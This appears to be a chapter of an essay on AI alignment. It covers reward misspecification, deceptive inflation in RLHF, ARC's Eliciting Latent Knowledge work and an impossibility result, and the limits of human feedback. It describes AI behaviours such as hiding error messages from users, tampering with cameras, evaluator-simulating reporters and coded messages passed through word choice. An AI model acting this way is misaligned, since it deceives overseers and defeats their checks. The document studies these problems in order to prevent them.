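Whether a small error in learned values does little harm, as Grace hoped, depends on what "small" means. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ and $J(x)$ its judged value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $e$, for any option at all. Let $a$ be the option that the judge rates highest and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V(a) \;\ge\; J(a)-e \;\ge\; J(b)-e \;\ge\; V(b)-2e.$$

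The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the judge rates $a$ at least as high as $b$. So the option the judge rates highest is at most $2e$ worse than the best one, however many options there are and however hard the system searches. The loss can be exactly $2e$. If $e$ is 1, the judge might rate an option worth 10 and an option worth 8 both at 9, and choosing the second would lose 2.

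A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose the judge values 999 of 1,000 plans exactly, and the best of these is worth 10. The judge values the last plan at 11, but it is really worth −100. The error on that plan is 111, so the mean error over all the plans is 0.111, about 1% of the value of the best plan. But picking the plan the judge values most gives −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110. The bound still holds, but $e$ is now 111, so it only limits the loss to 222.

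In this example, the harm grows as the system considers more plans. A system that picks one plan at random gets the bad one once in 1,000 times. If it draws ten different plans and takes the one the judge rates highest, the chance is 1%, because the bad plan wins whenever it is among the ten. With 100 plans the chance is 10%, and with all 1,000 it is certain. Testing would probably not catch the problem, since an auditor who checked 50 plans at random would miss the bad one 95% of the time. But if the judge learned the truth about that one plan, the loss would fall to zero.

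People who worry about learned values mostly mean the second kind of error, while Grace's examples, such as a slightly different concept of justice, look like the first. A judge who is nearly right about ordinary situations may be completely wrong when something has deceived them, for instance by tampering with the instruments they rely on. Such errors also fall outside ordinary human disagreement, because almost everyone would reject a plan that relied on this deception if they knew what it involved.

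Wentworth makes much the same distinction in his dialogue with Tyre, where he says an approximation is fine provided it is roughly right everywhere. Tyre recalled that at 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light, quick books. Page count had presumably been a fair guide to the books he was already reading, and it failed because he changed what he read in response to it. The harm in his case was minor. How bad the result is depends on the options outside the familiar range, and Wentworth's case for catastrophe relies on powerful systems having some very bad ones.

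Even a hard search for high-scoring options does not always end badly. One commenter on the dialogue had proved a result with Drake Thomas for the case where the judged score is the true value plus an independent error. If extremely large true values are less rare than extremely large errors, selecting harder keeps increasing the true value of what is selected. Another commenter answered that the errors people worry about depend on the option being judged. A plan that scores well by deceiving the judge has a large error because of that deception. The theorem does show that we cannot predict disaster from a judge's errors alone. We also need to know how the largest errors compare with the largest real gains, and which a system can reach more easily.

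### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what standard RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and the user sees only the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or send it where the user will not see it. A log with no error message might mean that the assistant left the system alone, or that it hid a failure.

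Suppose that leaving the system alone is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A user who thinks that 10% of silent logs conceal a failure will value a silent log at −0.6 and prefer it to a log that shows a failure, which is worth −5. The user would prefer the log that shows the failure only if they thought more than five in six silent logs concealed one. Below that threshold, every such comparison rewards the assistant for hiding its errors.

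Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. Write $J$ for the average true value of a way of behaving and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the average value it appears to have. The difference $J_{\mathrm{obs}}-J$ equals the average amount by which people overestimate the behaviour minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. With unlimited data, standard training favours the behaviour with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. That behaviour looks at least as good as the truly best one, so if it is actually worse, its difference must be larger. People must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, and hiding the error message is an example. In the second, overjustification, the system gives up some true value to make a good impression, perhaps by cluttering the log with needless detail.

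The theorem describes behaviour that fully maximises the learned score, so it shows which way training pushes the model but not how far. In the installation example, though, the individual comparisons are already wrong before any search begins. The proof also makes the generous assumption that evaluators weigh their beliefs fairly sensibly.

Even a mistaken judgement can show developers what an evaluator wants, if they know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded it. Standard training treats that reward as praise for putting the hand in front of the ball, whereas Lang and Forré would treat it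 as praise for grasping, because that is what the evaluators believed had happened.

The same idea can sometimes resolve the ambiguity in rankings of worlds. Let $k$ be the value you place on a genocide and $c$ the value you place on its being in the news. If you learn of genocides only from news broadcasts, your rankings reveal only the sum $k+c$. A sum of −10 is consistent with $k=-10$ and $c=0$, but also with $k=0$ and $c=-10$, which would mean that you object only to the coverage. Now suppose that a private letter convinces you that an unreported genocide has taken place, and you rate that world at −10 as well. Then $k$ is −10 and $c$ is 0, so the AI can no longer conclude that you would prefer a genocide to go unreported.

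Lang and Forré give a general condition under which feedback determines the value of every possible outcome. They treat an evaluator's belief as a list of how strongly various features are present, and assume that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of its features. The feedback is then sufficient if the evaluators' beliefs together cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If no evaluator ever believes that an unreported genocide has happened, the feedback cannot show how bad one is. Lang and colleagues found that the ambiguity left by the feedback disappears in some situations, but in others can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

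This answers the arguments from regular error and from hidden facts, but only where the developers know what evaluators believed. Developers rarely know this, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of the features in which people think. They suggest building an approximate model of people's beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models, but have so far only proposed it. Their method also takes the evaluator's standards as given, so it would recover the judgement the evaluator would make if informed, but it would not change the leukaemia answer.

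Tyre asked Wentworth about the more direct remedy of telling the raters everything. Wentworth thought that all-knowing raters would remove most of the problem. Even then, people's happiness and the ratings reporting it would match perfectly throughout training, so the data would not determine which of them the AI came to pursue, and the two could stop matching later. Tyre then proposed a weaker requirement, that the raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth answered that this might make their ratings safe to train on, but that anyone who could read an AI's knowledge that well would have better ways to align it than collecting ratings.

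## The case for drawing out what the model knows

Tyre's last suggestion was that evaluators should know everything the AI knows. Two years earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how developers could achieve this. Christiano, who had also led the early work on Atari games, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the paper. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world that its evaluators cannot observe or check. If developers could train a model to report this knowledge, they might be able to base training on evaluators' informed judgement even where evaluators could see very little for themselves.

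### The diamond and the camera

In the paper's main example, an imaginary building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could work out how to use them against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and produces a video of what the camera would show afterwards. People judge which of a sample of these videos look good, a reward model learns from their judgements, and a search procedure chooses the actions whose predicted video the reward model scores highest. People judge only the predicted results, so they don't have to understand the actions.

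Some action sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so they get the same score, and if the picture is easier to arrange, the search may well settle on it. Wentworth's worlds with and without a hidden genocide posed the same difficulty. But the predictor must predict what the camera will show after the picture goes up, and it could hardly do so accurately without representing the tampering in some way. The information the evaluators lack is therefore somewhere inside the system.

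Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases of knowledge instead of defining it formally. In these cases, some feature of the model's computation tracks a fact, and the model predicts better because of it.

Developers could install more cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras. The paper recommends such precautions but advises against depending on them, since a good enough planner might defeat any set of sensors, and people would be in a permanent arms race with their own AI. A better approach would be to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To do this, developers add a reporter, a part trained to answer people's questions about what the system knows. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state, so it can use everything the predictor has already worked out. Developers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as recordings in which a weak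 AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. They hope it will keep answering correctly when people can no longer check its answers.

### Two reporters with the same score

At least two very different reporters would do well in this training. One is a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true. The model might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and gives the description that fits them.

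A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's state, infers what a human evaluator who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. After a clumsy theft, both reporters report that the diamond is gone. After a theft that nobody could detect, the direct translator still reports that it is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Training compares a reporter's answers with labels that people supplied. If all the labels are correct, both reporters have the same loss, so the data don't favor either. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator does better because it reproduces people's mistakes, which is Yudkowsky's argument from regular errors. The new point is that training could produce the human simulator even if people made no mistakes.

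For this reason Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are perfect, and they think developers could get close enough to that. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another is better, or use an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They could also find the few labels that do most to make the reporter simulate people, and check those again. Learning from fewer examples would help too. If a reporter needs 10,000 labels and people get one in 100,000 wrong, there is about a 90% chance that none of the labels is wrong.

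### Facts from the model, judgement from people

The proposal covers less than its name suggests. Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions about the world that people already understand, and whose right answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" In a comment on ARC's announcement of the paper, Cotra explained that this question still counts if a thief stole the diamond with technology that no human could follow, because people can understand the outcome. The proposal excludes questions such as "How good are the consequences of this plan?", which people would have to answer themselves.

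In the care-home example, the evaluator could learn from a direct translator that the model had made up the figure in answer A. Learning this would be enough to move her to B, her informed judgement, but not to C, her reflective one.

A powerful AI would also have to act on questions that nobody has thought through yet. The paper's rough proposal is a chain of delegation. You would use the reporter to check plain facts about possible versions of yourself tomorrow, such as whether they had eaten and whether anyone had hurt them. You would pick the version you most trusted to decide what comes next, that person would pick a successor, and so on. The AI would then choose actions it expects the last person in the chain to approve of. It could predict that this person would want to be alive and to have kept their options open, even though it could not predict their opinions in any detail. People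 would thus have time to reflect before judging these questions, and the AI would keep them safe in the meantime.

Small mistakes at each step could still add up, though *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* replies that people who grow and change without AI run the same risk. Influence that nobody can recognise is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advert, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You could look back over those years and find nothing wrong, and a reporter limited to plain facts would not flag the advert. The paper suggests comparing many futures in which you saw different adverts, and distrusting a conclusion that you reach in only one of them, but it does not work this out in detail.

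Charlie Steiner, who commented on the announcement, doubted that facts separate so cleanly from human judgement. Whether a diamond is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about objects, and a system that searches hard may find cases where that matters. The paper answers this for many cases. Suppose someone swaps your chair for an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about what makes a chair the same chair, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A reporter could therefore handle many of these cases by explaining why things look as they do. Even so, a search that discards every plan with a plainly bad answer will choose from the remaining plans, which include the borderline cases Steiner worried about.

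### Better training data

The paper proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the trained reporter gives plainly false answers even though the predictor has the right information. One coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however unlikely the situation is.

The builder might first look for labels that are better than an onlooker's guess. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the recordings herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the onlookers check 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that simulates the onlookers gets this recording wrong, but one that simulates a very patient onlooker, who checks all 100, gets it right. The second reporter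 would fail only when the AI used a weakness that no person could think of, and the operator cannot provide examples of those.

AI assistants could help people understand more. The paper assumes these assistants are honest and good at science, but the breaker objects to their cost. Training can produce a network that predicts well without producing an explanation anyone could follow. A system that predicts how proteins fold, such as AlphaFold, may be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training, since they expect competition to tempt developers to skip an expensive one. If little extra is spent on assistants, the predictor may know things that people do not understand even with their help, and a reporter that simulates these assisted people would match every label.

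The builder can also search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. That avoids the slow work of explanation, but the best picture might not include diamonds or thieves. People who adopted it could predict what the camera would show and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest a few weeks later, reports the group's suspicion that better data will not be enough, and that training will have to take into account a reporter's inner structure as well as its answers.

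### Penalties meant to favour the translator

If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, a second criterion can decide between them. Let $L$ be a reporter's loss on the questions, $R$ some undesirable feature of how it works, and $\lambda$ a positive weight. Training then minimises

$$L + \lambda R.$$

Since $L$ is the same for both, training favors the one with the smaller $R$. The builder needs an $R$ that is always smaller for the direct translator.

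A penalty on complexity may favour the human simulator over the direct translator if the predictor is large enough. The direct translator looks simpler at first because it needs only to know where the predictor keeps a few facts, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything in the vault. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, and the direct translator may not. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only rough counts and think in terms of moving objects. To translate, a reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so an object with ten times as many cells takes about ten times as much storage. The rules that people use for the object's movements grow much more slowly, so the penalty favours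 the human simulator once the objects are large enough. The paper describes a version of this argument based on layers of physics as not very realistic, but suggests that translation could be complex for other reasons in the neural networks that developers already use.

A penalty on computation is harder to defeat. A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker imagines a predictor with $10^{13}$ components, where almost any question depends on a large share of them. Reading those components could take longer than imitating a person if the training questions call only for easy human reasoning. Harder questions might restore the translator's advantage, though not all would. Neither reporter could decipher an encrypted message, for example.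 The paper leaves open whether anyone could design a set of questions that works.

Another penalty depends on which parts of the predictor's computation a reporter uses. A predictor that simulates events in order computes where the diamond is before it computes the full video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which tears on camera an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has simulated the theft, but the human simulator also needs the later prediction of whether the screen will tear. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using late stages of the computation, such as the finished video.

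In the breaker's scenario, a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can therefore work out what people will believe before it can work out whether the diamond is safe. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would then report that the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it.

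The builder can also use the fact that translation depends on the details of one particular predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way, so developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to secretly playing Klingon to someone you have hired to translate Chinese. If they translate it just as smoothly, they have probably been making things up. But a reporter could evade the penalty by first checking whether it has the usual predictor, then simulating a person if it does and talking nonsense if it does not. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a vast simulation based on a few physical laws does.

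Checks across many cases come closest to separating the two reporters. Suppose the AI keeps reading one part of a computer's memory. People think this is harmless, but it often corrupts the camera. Each time, there is really a 49% chance of tampering and a separate 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People put the two chances at 1% each, so whenever the diamond looks safe they think the two explanations are equally likely. A human simulator would report tampering in about 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but both together in well under 1%. If events with those rates were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A direct translator would report tampering in 49%, a safe diamond in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence implies. Developers could check whether the two reports coincide too rarely without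 knowing what had happened in any single case.

A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would need information about where people's expectations go wrong, but a model only somewhat better than theirs, and far smaller than the predictor, might provide this information. The authors call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and consider such checks, combined with a limit on computation, one of the more promising approaches.

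### What the contest added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 in early 2022. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published, so winning did not mean solving the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none above $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had already considered most of the approaches, and it found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

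Many entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. For example, a second model could try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help because they carry information about what is really happening, while a human simulator's answers add no information beyond what is in the video. But a reporter can also pass on information through its choice of words. If it has 20 places where it can choose between two equivalent phrases, it can distinguish about a million states while saying nothing true about the diamond. Developers could allow only short answers and check that they are consistent, but the two models could still develop a code that uses the answers to questions the evidence does not settle, such as what is on the far side of the Moon. Whether somebody has tampered with the camera may be one of those questions.

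Rewarding answers that are useful to people does not work either. If people use the answers to predict what the camera will show, they do best with answers that fit their own understanding of the world, which are the answers a human simulator gives. When the camera falsely shows the diamond in place, the answer "the diamond is safe" leads people to predict the camera's image correctly.

Other entrants proposed to penalise any reporter whose inner workings would help another model predict what people believe. This should catch a human simulator, which works by predicting beliefs. But a scrambled version of the same program could give the same answers while its workings reveal almost nothing. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, the scrambled version may still take less than translating does.

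One prize went to a proposal to penalise answers that change sharply between similar situations. A thief might raise a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, developers would need to tell when two situations are close. However, the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence would change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change what it represents.

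Several entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and requiring each new reporter to differ only a little from the one before. The Alignment Research Center connects this with an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system which starts out honest will stay honest because doing so takes only small adjustments. The breaker answers that a predictor may acquire a second, very different way of predicting the world. A translator for the new method would have to be learned from scratch, and adding a human simulator could then be the smaller change. A counterexample on paper can't show how often this happens in real networks.

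### How strict the test should be

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case because they fear that one which works on AI systems of human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also think it is quicker to test ideas against simple imagined cases than to build and train each one. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

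Most optimists the authors had spoken to held one of two views. Some thought ordinary training on easy questions would lead to honest answers on hard ones, or that something else would work in practice. Others thought people could rely on weaker AI systems, whose work they can break down and check, until those systems had helped to solve the problem. Neither group needs a method that works in every imaginable case.

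Astral Codex Ten observes that many of the paper's objections will strike readers as speculative or nitpicky, as the paper itself acknowledges. The LessWrong post *elk shaving* describes the work as an endless series of caveats and quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that Christiano's complicated schemes have no chance of working in time. It also asks how trusting a reporter differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you. The two differ only if there is a reason to think the reporter is a direct translator, and the search for a training method is a search for such a reason.

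The complaint about strictness is partly justified. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Some counterexamples also depend on several difficult conditions holding at once. The contest rules required a proposal to cope with a predictor that is enormous, has a short description, and is harder to translate than a person is to simulate. A developer who has to choose a method soon would want to know how likely that combination is. The authors expect that a practical attempt would use many of the ideas they reject as complete solutions. But the lack of a guarantee matters in itself for a system whose first failure could do irreversible harm.

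### Honest answers and true answers

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues restated the problem in mathematical terms in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which show which variables affect which others. The variables include an agent's decisions and the score it receives.

Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $D$ the agent's answer and $o$ the information the agent has when it answers. Let $M^*$ be the true model of the environment and $M^A$ the agent's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it is correct, so that $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess:

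$$D = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o).$$

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose his linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he follows them when they are wrong, he gives his best guess but makes the wrong call. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He too is honest, but his mistake comes from a bad model of the world rather than a lack of information.

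Under this definition, an honest answer gives the agent's best guess but need not say how confident the agent is. An agent that thinks there is a 51% chance of a bug can say without qualification that there is one and still count as honest, though people who rely on the answer might disagree.

Theorem 4.1 states when honest and truthful answers coincide. Suppose that the agent's information settles the matter, so that the true value $y^*$ has $\Pr_{M^*}(Y=y^* \mid o)=1$. Then, in suitable environments, there is a level of capability above which the agent's best guess is always correct:

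$$\arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) = y^*.$$

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. They showed that an agent which scores almost as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have an almost accurate model of how that environment works. Let $\delta$ be the most that the agent's average score ever falls short of the best possible. The error in its probabilities is then at most $C\delta$, for some constant $C$ that depends on the environment, so

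$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y^* \mid o) \ge 1 - C\delta.$$

When $C\delta$ is below one half, the agent considers the true answer more likely than all the others combined. If $C$ were 10, a shortfall $\delta$ below 0.05 would be enough. For such agents, rewarding true answers means rewarding honest ones. Developers can do that without seeing what the agent believes, but they need to know which answers are true.

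### When the evaluator decides what counts as true

In practice the reward comes from an evaluator with a best guess $E$. The agent scores 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always answers $E$ an evaluation simulator. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a program or another AI.

Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Formally, a mistake is learnable if for some training question

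$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y \mid o) \ne \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid o).$$

The left-hand side is the best guess about what the evaluator will think, and the right-hand side is the best guess about the truth. By the theorem, every robustly capable agent (one that gets the highest possible average score under every condition considered) is then dishonest. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a piece of code has a bug, but there is a 90% chance that the evaluator will pass it. Answering "correct" scores 0.9 on average, and "faulty" scores 0.1. An agent that maximises its score therefore answers "correct", even though it believes the code is faulty.

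This theorem formalizes Yudkowsky's argument from regular errors. Random errors are again harmless, as long as the evaluator's most likely verdict is still the true one. The theorem doesn't show how often a capable agent would be dishonest, because it defines an agent as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer. An agent trained by an evaluator with a single blind spot might be honest about everything else.

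Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Let $S$ be the set of conditions that training covers. Suppose that the evaluator's best guess is right throughout $S$ but wrong under at least one condition outside it. Write $U$ for a score that rewards matching the truth and $\tilde U$ for a score that rewards matching the evaluator. For every condition $\sigma$ in $S$, the same ways of answering are optimal for both:

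$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in S,$$

where $\pi$ is a way of answering. An agent that aims at $\tilde U$ therefore does as well in training as one that aims at $U$, and the two part only where the evaluator begins to err. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are equally capable on $S$, it may produce the evaluation simulator and not the honest agent.

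### Ten thousand snippets and a hundred more

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. To put numbers on their example, suppose that an engineer correctly labels 10,000 snippets that are simple enough to check, and that the model can recognise every bug. Developers could end up with an honest reporter, which gives the model's own assessment, or an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's label. Both would agree with all 10,000 labels, and another million snippets of the same kind would not distinguish them.

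Now the developers ask about 100 snippets with subtler problems. The engineer would misjudge 40 of them. The honest reporter gets all 100 right, while the evaluation simulator repeats the engineer's 40 mistakes and gets 60 right. Those mistakes may well matter most, since an attacker would look for bugs that engineers miss.

If the engineer marks the answers, the result reverses, and the evaluation simulator scores 100 out of 100 while the honest reporter scores 60. Suppose the developers add her verdicts to the training data, hoping that harder examples will help. The honest reporter now disagrees with 40 of the 10,100 labels and the evaluation simulator with none. Training might have produced either reporter before, under Theorem 5.2, but now Theorem 5.1 applies and the best-scoring reporter is dishonest.

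A few labels from a better source would be enough to expose this particular simulator. If someone established the truth about five of the 100 snippets, picked at random, the simulator would have a 93% chance of getting at least one wrong. But a reporter could instead predict the verdicts of whoever supplied the better labels. Some entrants in the prize contest proposed training on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might extrapolate only to a judge somewhat more careful than any in the series, who would still miss some tampering.

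### What the impossibility result leaves open

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. This premise already contains much of the conclusion, because once the proof has shown that an evaluation simulator can be fully capable on the training conditions, a method that might produce any capable agent might produce that one. The theorem also gives no probability, so it would hold even if only one training run in a million produced an evaluation simulator.

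The paper's summary rules out certainty for any feedback-based method that depends only on an agent's behaviour, which is slightly more than Theorem 5.2 establishes. Two agents can behave identically in training while the learning algorithm reaches one of them far more easily, because it favours simple solutions or builds on concepts the model already has. Carlsmith's point about concepts learned early would be a reason to expect such a preference. A preference that nobody understands gives developers no guarantee, but it could still mean that training usually produces honest reporters. Experiments on how models generalise beyond what their evaluators can check are directly relevant to whether it does.

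The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This sets aside the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's, which lies behind all of ARC's counterexamples. The impossibility result is more worrying as a result, because there is no guarantee even when translation is easy. The encouraging result, Theorem 4.1, is less useful, because it doesn't cover agents whose concepts differ from ours. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that an answer does not change the world in ways that affect the score. That is reasonable for a system that only labels code, but not for one that also runs the vault.

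The premise of Theorem 5.2 no longer applies if developers deliberately favour some solutions over others. In the code example, suppose the honest reporter needs 40 units of computation for each answer and the evaluation simulator needs 60. A small penalty on computation would then select the honest reporter, even though both give identical answers in training. If the simulator needed less computation than the reporter, the same penalty would select the simulator. The breaker's counterexamples describe situations where this would happen, and developers would have to find out whether their own model is in one of them.

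Developers could also use the model's internals, as Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. A prize-winning entry by Demski shows how this might work and why it is difficult. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the computation, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. For instance, if the change has made the diamond disappear, the reporter should no longer say that a thief is trying to reach it. A direct translator should pass, because its answers depend on what the predictor represents. But a reporter could also treat the change as a coded message meaning "suppose the diamond is gone", and then answer as a person imagining that would. To rule this out, developers would need to identify the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond without relying on the reporter.

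## How judging value differs from recognising a face

Grace's argument that machines could learn values as they have learned faces depends on how alike the two tasks are. Perceptual recognition means identifying what is in front of you, such as a face in an image. Photographs of faces exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and each one contains everything needed to see that it shows a face. People agree about what it shows, and if somebody gets it wrong, others can prove it. Evaluative judgements vary widely in all four respects.

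### Photographs and verdicts

A face generator learns from photographs, not from people's ratings of how face-like an image is. Each photograph records the shape of a real face, whatever the person who collected it believes about faces. People do choose which photographs to include, and they may leave out some kinds of face.

A reward model learns which answers are good only from evaluators' judgements, so when an evaluator is wrong, the training data contains no other kind of evidence to correct the error. Developers could train a face generator the same way, by showing people pairs of random images and asking which looks more like a face. The generator would learn a lot about faces, because people are good at spotting them, but it would also learn from their habit of seeing faces in clouds and electrical sockets.

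Language models do have something closer to photographs. They first learn from writing in which people comfort, cheat, thank and forgive one another, and this writing doesn't depend on the evaluators' judgements. But it mixes kindness with flattery and cruelty, while a collection of face photographs consists almost entirely of faces. Writers often say which is which, but that is also a human judgement. Programs that pass their tests and games that end in a win are better examples because success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the result, though they cover only the goals that somebody has managed to turn into a test.

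### What the judge can see

You can tell that a photograph shows a face without knowing anything about the person's past or future, but judging an answer often depends on facts outside it. The care-home evaluator couldn't see whether the figure was true, what the mother wanted or what the son would do next. She might also have missed something on the page, since attention is limited.

Experts also find it hard to judge a response's value from its text alone. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist said that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that the same response could suit one patient and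 harm another, so a rater has to imagine the reader, and two raters may imagine different people. Developers could give raters some of the missing information, such as the user's age, but nobody can tell them about effects that will take months to appear.

Faces raise the same problem when the question is about something the picture doesn't show. A photograph can't show whether a stranger keeps his promises, yet people readily rate strangers' faces for trustworthiness. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that people tend to agree on such ratings despite limited evidence that they are accurate. So what the judge has to decide matters more than whether the judge sees a face or a text.

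### How far people agree

Kramer and colleagues asked students at the University of York six questions about the same 200 photographs. Ten students rated how masculine or feminine each person looked, another ten rated how dominant, and so on, all on a scale from 1 to 7. After the students had finished, the researchers asked them, without warning, to rate all the photographs again in a new order.

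The researchers measured agreement with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such tendency. For unfamiliar faces, a student's two sets of gender ratings had an average correlation of 0.87, and two different students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. How well people agree with themselves roughly limits how well they can agree with others, and gender ratings came close to that limit while dominance ratings fell well short. Squaring the correlation between two students gives the proportion of variation they share, which is 62% for gender and 14% for dominance. Carelessness can't explain the whole difference, because students repeated their own dominance ratings much better than they matched other people's.

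The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Each question had only ten raters, most of them young women. They gave both sets of ratings in one session, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Half the photographs showed men and half women, which makes agreement about gender easy.

Many studies report a statistic that hides this kind of disagreement. Cronbach's alpha measures how reliable a group's average rating is. If the average correlation between two raters is $r$ and there are $k$ raters, it is roughly

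$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With an average correlation between raters of $r = 0.1$ and 80 raters, Cronbach's alpha is 0.90, although any two raters barely agree. A reward model trained on many people's judgements could likewise learn a very stable average that describes few of those people well.

Other studies separate shared taste from private taste. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then to rate them all again a week later. Let $V_S$ be the variation that arises because some pictures are more popular than others, and $V_P$ the variation that arises because particular people like particular pictures more or less than their general popularity would suggest. The private share of taste, known as the beholder index, is

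$$\frac{V_P}{V_P+V_S}.$$

The second round of ratings lets researchers remove most of the random variation from both quantities. Among women who rated by their own taste, the private share was 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces.

Leder and colleagues told the other women to rate the pictures as people in general would, much as OpenAI's contractors had to guess what users wanted. The private share fell only to 0.68 for art and 0.27 for faces. So asking evaluators to set their own taste aside may not reduce its influence much, especially when they know little about what others like.

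The pattern holds in larger samples. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings by Australian twins. Using one twin from each pair, it found that differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Some evaluations are therefore mostly shared, and a model could learn those from almost anyone.

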